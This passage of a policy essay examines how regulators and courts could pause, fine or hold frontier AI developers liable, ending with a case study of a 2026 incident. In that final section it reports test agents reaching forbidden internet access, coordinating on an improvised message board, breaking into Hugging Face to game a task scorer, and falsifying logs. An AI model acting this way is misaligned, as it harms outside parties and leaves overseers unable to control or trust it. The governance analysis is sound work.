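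A separate warning level gives a company time to prepare before it has to stop. For example, under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It set the warning level so that effective compute would have to grow sixfold from there to reach the dangerous capability. A model just below the warning level could then undergo a fourfold increase before the next test without reaching that capability, provided that capabilities rose with compute as expected.

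Google DeepMind has used a similar system. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert level for assistance with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. False alarms at the alert level matter little because they lead only to preparation.

### Pausing together

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors and may prevent little harm if one of them soon releases a similar model. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its work and notify other developers, which should pause related work too. They would resume only after studying the capability and putting adequate precautions in place. Companies could do this voluntarily, by contract or through a shared auditor,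 or a law could require it.

A pause can need much less evidence if competitors pause too. In the earlier example, a wrongful restriction did 1 unit of harm and a missed case did 9, which gave a threshold of 10%. If a competitor's similar model would cause two thirds of those 9 units anyway, a lone pause prevents only 3, and the threshold rises to 25%. If everyone pauses, the pause again prevents all 9 units, and no one loses ground to rivals. If that lost ground made up 0.8 units of the harm from a wrongful restriction, only 0.2 units remain, and the threshold drops to about 2%.

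Those figures assume that everyone complies. A company outside the agreement could take the others' customers and still build the dangerous model. Competitors that agree to halt development may also be breaking antitrust law, so governments would probably have to authorise the arrangement. A failed test at one company is only indirect evidence about another's model. It should be enough to require the others to test for the same capability immediately, but a long pause should depend on their own results.

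On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed coordinated limits on AI capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that laboratories would agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

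The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to each of the n words (strictly, word fragments) that actually came next, then:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Like training compute, perplexity is a definite number that can be calculated before any incident occurs.

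Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text.

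Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone to decide when development must stop. They matter less if perplexity serves as a first filter, as compute does, and crossing a limit leads to tests for specific dangers. The requirement that the developer demonstrate its safeguards before going further is the part of the proposal most worth keeping.

### Who should have to prove what

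The burden of proof will decide many disputes over pauses, because evidence about frontier models is so often inconclusive, as METR found at Anthropic.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, which holds most of the evidence, can run the missing tests and profits from the model. When the regulator has the burden, a company can benefit from not knowing what its model does. Drug companies have to prove a drug is safe before they can sell it, so they have an incentive to find out what it does.

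Drug companies can run clinical trials, but nobody has an equivalent method for proving that a general-purpose model is safe. If testers fail to make a model do something dangerous, a more skilful tester might still succeed, or the model may have recognised the test. A duty to prove general safety could therefore amount to a ban. It would also let an official who disliked a company stop its work by calling all its evidence inadequate, a serious worry when a single cabinet member can issue the order.

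The burden of proof should be split between the regulator and the developer. The regulator should first present facts that indicate a specific danger. The developer should then answer that concern with evidence it can reasonably produce. If a model copied files to an outside server, for example, the developer would have to explain how the model reached the server and show that it can no longer do so. If the developer cannot, the regulator may presume that the danger continues. The developer would not have to show that the model was incapable of any other harm.

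How much the developer must prove should also depend on what the regulator wants to stop. The regulator could reasonably require a developer to address a published list of dangers before it releases an unusually capable model, even if nothing suspicious has happened, because the developer chooses the release date and nobody relies on the model yet. The regulator should have to prove the danger itself if it wants to permanently withdraw a model from existing users. The split burden best suits pauses in training and internal use.

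### Whether each renewal should need more evidence

A natural design allows a short pause on weak evidence and requires more evidence each time the authority renews it. The added length alone does not justify the higher requirement. For example, a 45-day pause might do 1 unit of harm if the system is safe and prevent a net 9 units if it is dangerous. If both figures double for a 90-day pause, either pause is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 10%.

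The threshold rises if the cost grows faster than the benefit, for example because customers move permanently to a competitor. Suppose the figures are as follows:

| Order | Cost if the model is harmless | Harm prevented if it is dangerous | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 45 days | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Next 90 days | 6 | 18 | 25% |
| Another 90 days | 18 | 18 | 50% |

The authority initially estimates a 30% probability that the model is dangerous, which is enough for the first pause order. During the pause, its engineers run an inquiry that would detect 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If the inquiry flags the model, the probability rises to 84% and the authority can renew the order twice. Otherwise, the probability falls to 15% and the order should lapse. Under a constant threshold of 10%, the pause would continue even at 15%.

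This works only if the engineers can investigate properly. Suppose the developer withholds records, so that the inquiry would confirm only 20% of real cases. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only to about 27%, just enough for the first renewal. After another 90 days of obstruction, the probability falls to 23%, below the 50% needed for the next renewal, so the developer would get its model back by waiting. Time during which a company withholds relevant records should therefore not count towards the limit, and the authority should be able to draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.

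Fixed increases in the required probability of danger also fail when the possible harm is extreme. If the pause prevented 1,000 times as much harm as in the table, the threshold for the third order would be only 0.1%, so requiring proof that the danger was more likely than not would set it 500 times too high. Instead, each stage should require better evidence. A first order could rest on a credible report of a specific danger. A renewal should need records or tests checked by someone outside the investigating team, and later renewals should also need the agreement of a court or an independent panel.

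The FRONTIER Act partly does this. It requires more for the first final order than for the provisional one, but renewals then need only a fresh finding of the same kind. Its orders can also cover part of a model's use, so a restriction can be reduced in stages. In the example, a 15% probability was too low to justify another 90 days of complete shutdown. Suppose cutting the model's access to outside networks would cause a loss of 0.5 units if the model were harmless and prevent 12 units of harm if it were dangerous. The threshold for that restriction would be 4%, so the authority should let the model run again but keep it disconnected.

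## What evidence supports fines and liability

Fines and damages respond to what a developer has already done, unlike a pause, which responds to what its model might do next. How hard they are to justify depends on the accusation, because proving that a developer caused harm is usually much harder than proving that it failed in a duty, such as reporting an incident or letting inspectors in.

### Why a failed duty is easier to prove

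In 2006 European Commission inspectors searching the offices of E.ON, a German energy company, left documents in a room overnight and sealed the door. In the morning they found the seal broken. E.ON suggested that a cleaning fluid or vibrations might have damaged it. The Commission fined the company €38 million without proof that any documents were missing, and the EU's courts upheld the fine.

An AI regulator could use the same approach. If a model copied files to an outside server, each possible ground for a sanction would need different proof:

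| Ground | What someone has to prove | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refused access | The developer received a lawful request and did not comply | The correspondence |
| Misleading answer | The answer was wrong, and the developer should have known | The answer and a record that contradicts it |
| Unreported incident | The event met the legal definition, and the developer knew enough to report it | Logs and internal messages |
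| Poor risk management | The developer's precautions were inadequate | Expert opinion on safety practice |
| Damage | The model was defective and caused a particular loss | Records from both sides, and expert opinion |

If a claim for damages depends on three independent facts, each 80% likely, the chance that all three are true is 51%. If a refusal of access depends on two independent facts, each 95% likely, the chance that both are true is 90%. Courts usually ask whether each fact meets the standard of proof and don't multiply the probabilities, but a defendant still has more ways to win when a claim depends on more disputed facts.

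Fines for breaching a duty make a low investigation threshold enforceable. If a regulator had to prove a model dangerous before it could fine the developer for withholding a log, the developer could defeat the inquiry by withholding the log. But the duty has to be clear. The EU dispute over what counts as a "serious incident" shows that a failure to report can also be hard to prove.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

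The AI Act's rule on fines for general-purpose models, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, covers a developer that intentionally or negligently:

- broke the relevant rules of the Act
- failed to answer a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failed to comply with a measure the Commission requested, such as a restriction on the model
- refused access for an evaluation

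The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Refusing an information request is enough for a fine on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

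Merger control shows how a similar rule can work. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the review of the WhatsApp purchase. Facebook had told officials that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services, but the Commission found that Facebook staff already knew this was possible. The Commission did not have to show that the merger had harmed anyone, and its approval of the deal stood.

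Article 101 is weakened as a tool for obtaining evidence because the maximum fine is the same for hiding a record as for the infringement the record would prove. A developer whose logs would also expose it to lawsuits might prefer to pay the fine for withholding them. A penalty that grew every day would discourage this, but Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments only in its rules for setting amounts, and does not clearly empower the Commission to impose them.

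Before fining a developer, the European Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission's July 2026 regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to reply and lets it ask for longer. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. Three weeks would be tight if the developer's engineers had to rerun tests on an old version of the model, so the Commission should readily grant extensions in technical cases.

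The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings cite, with other parties' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the rest of the file in full, and even they cannot see the Commission's or the scientific panel's internal documents. Keeping rivals' secrets from the developer's staff is sensible, but its engineers may be best able to spot a mistake in the technical evidence.

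The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. The period restarts each time the Commission takes an investigative step, such as requesting documents, but the total is normally limited to ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act does not specify a standard of proof. In antitrust cases, EU courts give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt, and they would probably do the same here. A good rule would distinguish carelessness from intent. "More likely than not" would be enough for a modest fine when a developer carelessly misses a deadline. A large fine for deliberately misleading a regulator should require clear and convincing evidence, because the charge resembles fraud, one of Chief Justice Burger's examples of where that standard applies.

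### Penalties in American states

Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, breaks its own safety framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For the other violations, the penalty provision does not mention intent or negligence, so they should be easier to prove than an infringement in the EU.

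New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither the RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 applies until January 2027, so nobody has yet had to pay under either law.

The amounts are small for the largest developers. A company with $20 billion in revenue would risk a fine roughly 600 times as large in the EU as for a single violation in California. Another drawback of the penalty for breaking a safety framework is that the company writes the promises that the state enforces. Unless the law specifies what frameworks must contain, the penalty could encourage vague ones, because a promise to take "appropriate" precautions is nearly impossible to break, while a promise to test a model every three months is easy to check.

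### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Fines go to the state, so injured people have to claim damages separately. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. It covers software and treats AI system providers as manufacturers. After a correction in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but a product that is substantially modified, including by a software update, counts as new.

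Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover losses from death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction of data not used for work. A developer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market. If an unreleased prototype broke into a company's servers, the company would therefore recover nothing.

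The claimant must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do, the directive makes this proof easier. A claimant with enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must also apply several presumptions:

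| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | A causal link |
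| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 EU court ruling that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed much more often than normal, even without proof of a fault in that particular device. An unusually high failure rate in one version of an AI model might support a similar argument.

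Under the European Union's directive, a court must take a recall or other official safety measure into account, but according to the preamble, such a measure does not in itself create a presumption of a defect. A staged scheme needs this rule because if every precautionary pause made a developer liable for damages, developers would resist even short pauses and regulators would hesitate to order them.

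### A claim against a model developer, step by step

Suppose a woman in Germany buys an AI agent in January 2027 to sort the files on her home computer. The agent copies her family photographs to an unknown server and deletes the originals. She has no backup, and a specialist charges €4,000 to recover the photographs. The directive covers the deletion but not the leak, which falls under data protection law.

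She shows the court similar complaints from other users and the agent's activity history, which places it in that folder at the time. This evidence should make her claim plausible. The test resembles the one in *Twombly*, except that she has to offer some evidence as well as allegations. The court could then order the developer to disclose its tests of how the agent handles deletion and the full log of her session. It would probably refuse a demand for the model's weights, because disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. It could also make the developer compile the evidence in a form she can understand.

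If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Lost files are a typical result of faulty file handling, so the court could also presume that the defect caused the loss, and the woman could win without anyone explaining what the model did.

Suppose instead that the developer hands over the log, and it contains a deletion command that neither side can explain. If the agent is at fault in 40% of such complaints, and this log entry is six times as likely when it is at fault, the odds of fault rise from 2:3 to 4:1, or 80%. German judges must normally be fully convinced, so 80% might not be enough. But the claimant can't reasonably be expected to explain the inner workings of an AI model, and the directive does not require her to. If the court agrees that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is "likely".

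This presumption would help her less in Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already "more likely than not". The directive does not define "likely", so courts in different countries may interpret the word differently.

The developer can still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that malware issued the command or that the woman approved the deletion. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law excludes that defence. But the preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable for the harm if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to decide how the two rules fit together. They could reasonably reject the defence when researchers knew that this kind of failure could occur, even if nobody could have predicted when.

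### What the EU lost with the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have covered fault-based claims for any type of damage by any type of victim, including companies and people with purely financial losses, whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

The proposal would also have let people seek disclosure before they sued, according to *AI Liability*, an analysis by the German think tank cep. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. In some cases, the court would also have presumed a link between a proven fault and the AI system's output. These claims now depend on each country's rules on fault and evidence.

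The loss for frontier AI is smaller than it appears, because the disclosure rules covered only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, mainly those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment. A company attacked by a general-purpose model might not have benefited from them. A better replacement would let any victim request the records of a specific incident from the developer of the model involved.

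### How American suits have fared

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of several US lawsuits against AI companies, Megan Garcia blamed a chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, according to the Center for Humane Technology, which supported the suit. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

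The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both sides rely on the same conversations, so the dispute is mostly about causation.

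In February 2026 a judge coordinated *Raine* with similar cases and paused all 12 until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of them use "negligence per se", the rule that breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. Proof that a defendant breached a duty can therefore help a claim for damages, but the claimant must still prove that the breach caused the harm.

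A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 the judge refused to halt the case in favour of a related state case because he doubted the state court would resolve every issue (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

The families in *Garcia* and *Raine* could describe specific conversations because they had found the chats. xAI lacked comparable evidence and had less success when it sued OpenAI, accusing it of taking trade secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 and did not allow another attempt. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. Someone harmed by a developer's internal model could face the same difficulty.

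OpenAI has also asked a court to dismiss a widow's suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October 2026 that constitutional free speech protections do not shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

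Discovery has produced a great deal of evidence in a copyright case against OpenAI. The law firm Anderson Kill reports that Judge Wang ordered the company to produce a 1% sample of its output logs, excluding temporary and deleted chats, despite its objections about privacy and cost. A sample like this is good for measuring common behaviour but poor for finding rare events. If a model did something dangerous in 100 conversations, a random 1% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, compared with a 1% chance if it happened only once.

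Courts can also impose a narrow restriction before trial. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. His former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The judge could act on unproven allegations because the order affected a single account for about three weeks.

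*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. That accusation should be easier to prove than a wrongful death, because the state can compare what the company told the public with what its staff knew. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

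The complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Using a company's public statements against it is fair, but doing so gives other developers a reason to disclose less. That strengthens the case for giving promptly filed incident reports the limited legal protection discussed earlier.

### Damages for a catastrophe nobody could pay for

A common objection to relying on lawsuits is that they cannot deter the worst disasters, because a bankrupt developer cannot pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a shortcut that creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 million. The developer would therefore not gain from spending $20 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though society would.

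In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil accepts this problem and proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in smaller cases where the developer can still pay. These awards would charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

In the example, $95 million of the expected harm is more than the developer could pay. Suppose the same shortcut also creates a 10% chance of a smaller accident. A $950 million punitive award for that accident would raise the developer's expected costs by $95 million, from $5 million to $100 million. Its expected costs would then equal the expected harm from the catastrophe, and the $20 million precaution would be worth taking.

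Weil would combine these awards with strict liability, which makes developers pay for damage even if they were careful, and with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026)). Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite, which is subject to strict liability. Insurance would increase the money available to victims, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

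The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can prove. The award in the example would be $9.5 billion if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, and $95 million if it were 1 in a million. Experts could honestly disagree by that much, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between their estimates.

American law would also limit such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, the award in the example would be 95 times the compensation. California, like many states, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, and a developer that was merely unlucky would not have acted with any of these.

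Such damages also raise a fairness problem, because two developers might take the same shortcut, but only the one whose model happened to cause a small accident would owe $950 million. Weil can reply that both faced the same expected cost when they took the risk. That answer is good if the aim is deterrence, but weaker if punitive damages are supposed to reflect how badly someone behaved.

Weil concedes that companies might also eliminate small accidents without doing much about large ones. For example, a filter that stopped an agent from deleting family photographs might do nothing to stop it from seizing control of a network. Weil proposes tying punitive damages closely to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This makes the award more sensible but adds another quantity to estimate. Very large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide accidents.

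These problems support the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues instead that liability directly targets the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. But a regulator can fine a developer for withholding safety records even if no one has been hurt, and can prove the case without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

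Weil's method could still help lawmakers decide how large those fines should be. They could set higher maximums in advance for failures closely linked to catastrophic risk, such as concealing a loss of control over a model. A court would then need clear and convincing evidence only of the failure, because lawmakers would have already used the disputed estimate of the wider risk to set the maximum.

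## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions about six weeks earlier. Like the unexplained log of copied files, that first sighting was odd but could have meant very little. OpenAI has since published enough dates to compare what its staff knew at each point with what the thresholds would have required.

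### What OpenAI saw before the attack

According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run received a task on 8 May that required internet access, which the set-up blocked. The agent tried to get access anyway and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

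Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also saw that the agents were using the internal service as a message board and as a way further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

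Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the service down. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that the agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route they had found. But the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, which other staff had seen in May and June. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

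The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, with a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach only after a separate internal alert on 19 July. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the breach. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and announced its involvement on 21 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the internal prototype model that was mainly responsible.

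The press has sometimes merged these events. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. According to OpenAI, the May sighting came during a period of training runs, and the advice to let a test continue came a month later. The difference matters because the staff who gave that advice had more evidence than the team in May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

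### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

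The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to still get a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Some agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task but joined in anyway.

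Wijk and colleagues had generous access by the standards of outside testing, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. They also had some important limits:

- They spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits.
- OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May sighting.
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat were outside their remit.
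- OpenAI could redact anything not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.
- The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The investigators say that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they considered whether it might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. Their candour makes the report more credible, but that concern is a reason not to rely on voluntary investigations alone.

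As a result, the independent evidence is strongest on what the agents did during the attack. The account of who at OpenAI knew what in May relies on OpenAI's own statements. A regulator assessing whether the company had managed its risks properly would need to see the internal messages.

A regulator should check a developer's logs against the receiving company's records, partly because an agent may have falsified the logs. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found places where an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran, though the falsifications they saw were small.

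### How the EU responded

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this a day later, so it must have notified the Commission well within the Code of Practice's five-day deadline.

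The day before the officials spoke, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The officials said they expected more information from both developers and might follow up more formally.

The AI Office sent a general round of requests in August and also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents, but accounts differ on when. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named both companies as recipients on 9 October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed on 14 October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

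Commissioner Virkkunen named no company in her public remarks on either date. On 9 October she said only that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which sounds like the August round. But that round left out some developers already in close contact with the Commission, and OpenAI and Anthropic would fit that description. Most likely, the two companies first handed over documents voluntarily, then received formal questions about the incidents before mid-October.

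The Commission later confirmed the two names. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says that the panel has contributed questions to the requests since its special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The AI Office asked both companies about every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk.

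On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also raised much heavier measures. Asked about OpenAI's agents, he said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or "even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The threat did not fit this incident very well, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype and there was nothing to recall from customers.

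In its November account, the Commission mentions no model test, restriction or fine. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the questions with the full range of steps, from evaluations to fines. Demanding any particular penalty seems premature, since the answers should determine what comes next, but it is reasonable to demand that the AI Office test a model if the answers are inadequate.

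Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit in the United States, in addition to the October suits by state attorneys general.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

Constantin reports that lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model from the Act until its developer puts the model on the market. OpenAI says the main model was a prototype it never intended to release. On the lawyers' reading, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to report what the prototype did, and the AI Office cannot demand access to it.

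The Commission takes a broader view. Virkkunen called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), and the AI Office's questions cover every breach of containment.

The best argument is that many of the Act's duties concern how a company manages risk. OpenAI sells other powerful models in the EU and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they pose. If its test environment failed to contain a prototype, it might also fail to contain the next model OpenAI plans to sell. The Commission can therefore ask about the prototype to find out whether OpenAI is meeting its duties for the models the Act does cover.

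A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack, and its agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI does not describe this model as internal-only. If it was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption for the model's part in the incident, although the company could still argue that the exemption covers tests of a new version.

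The Commission might also argue, less convincingly, that the exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions" and that Hugging Face's servers counted as such conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside the laboratory.

The Commission has a better case than the lawyers on whether it can ask questions about containment, but a weaker one on whether it can inspect or restrict the prototype itself. That would be a serious gap, because the prototype drove most of the attack. Lawmakers could close it by applying the reporting and inspection rules to any model above the Act's compute threshold, whether or not the developer plans to sell it.

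### What each threshold would have required

Neither the EU's enforcement powers nor the FRONTIER Act was available at the time. The Commission's powers began after the attack, and the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. If both had been in force, the tests would have come out roughly as follows:

| Test | Late May: forbidden internet access | 5 July: agents had controlled an internal service | 20 July: agents had broken into Hugging Face |
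|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to report | No | Doubtful | Disputed |
| EU information request | Met | Met | Met |
| EU test of the model | Only if the Act covers it | The same | The same |
| EU interim measure | No | Arguable, if the Act covers the model | Stronger, on the same condition |
| FRONTIER Act duty to report | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | Probably | Almost certainly |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | No | No | Doubtful |

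In May, the EU's reporting duty would not have applied because none of the harms it lists had occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled the agents because it could switch them off at any time. The other federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have fitted better because it covers signs that a model is seeking unauthorised access to systems. If either bill had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due by about 2 June, more than a month before the attack.

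The AI Office could have met the threshold for an information request, because it needs no suspicion to ask for records. But it did not know about the May sighting, and OpenAI had no clear duty to tell anyone about it.

A compulsory pause in May would have been excessive, because one team had seen some forbidden internet access and nobody had yet worked out what it meant. By 20 July the evidence was overwhelming, but officials might still have been unable to issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, which would have required them to find an imminent catastrophic risk. They could have argued that the same agents might attack a hospital or a power grid next, but what the agents had done fell far short of that. More proof of the break-in would not have helped, because the obstacle was the size of the harm.

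The main failure was therefore that nobody had a clear legal duty to apply a threshold as the evidence built up. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May did not have to report it to an outside authority, and what it knew did not reach the leaders who dealt with the outage in July. A written report in May would at least have put the sighting on file, so that someone could have connected it to the outage before the tests resumed.

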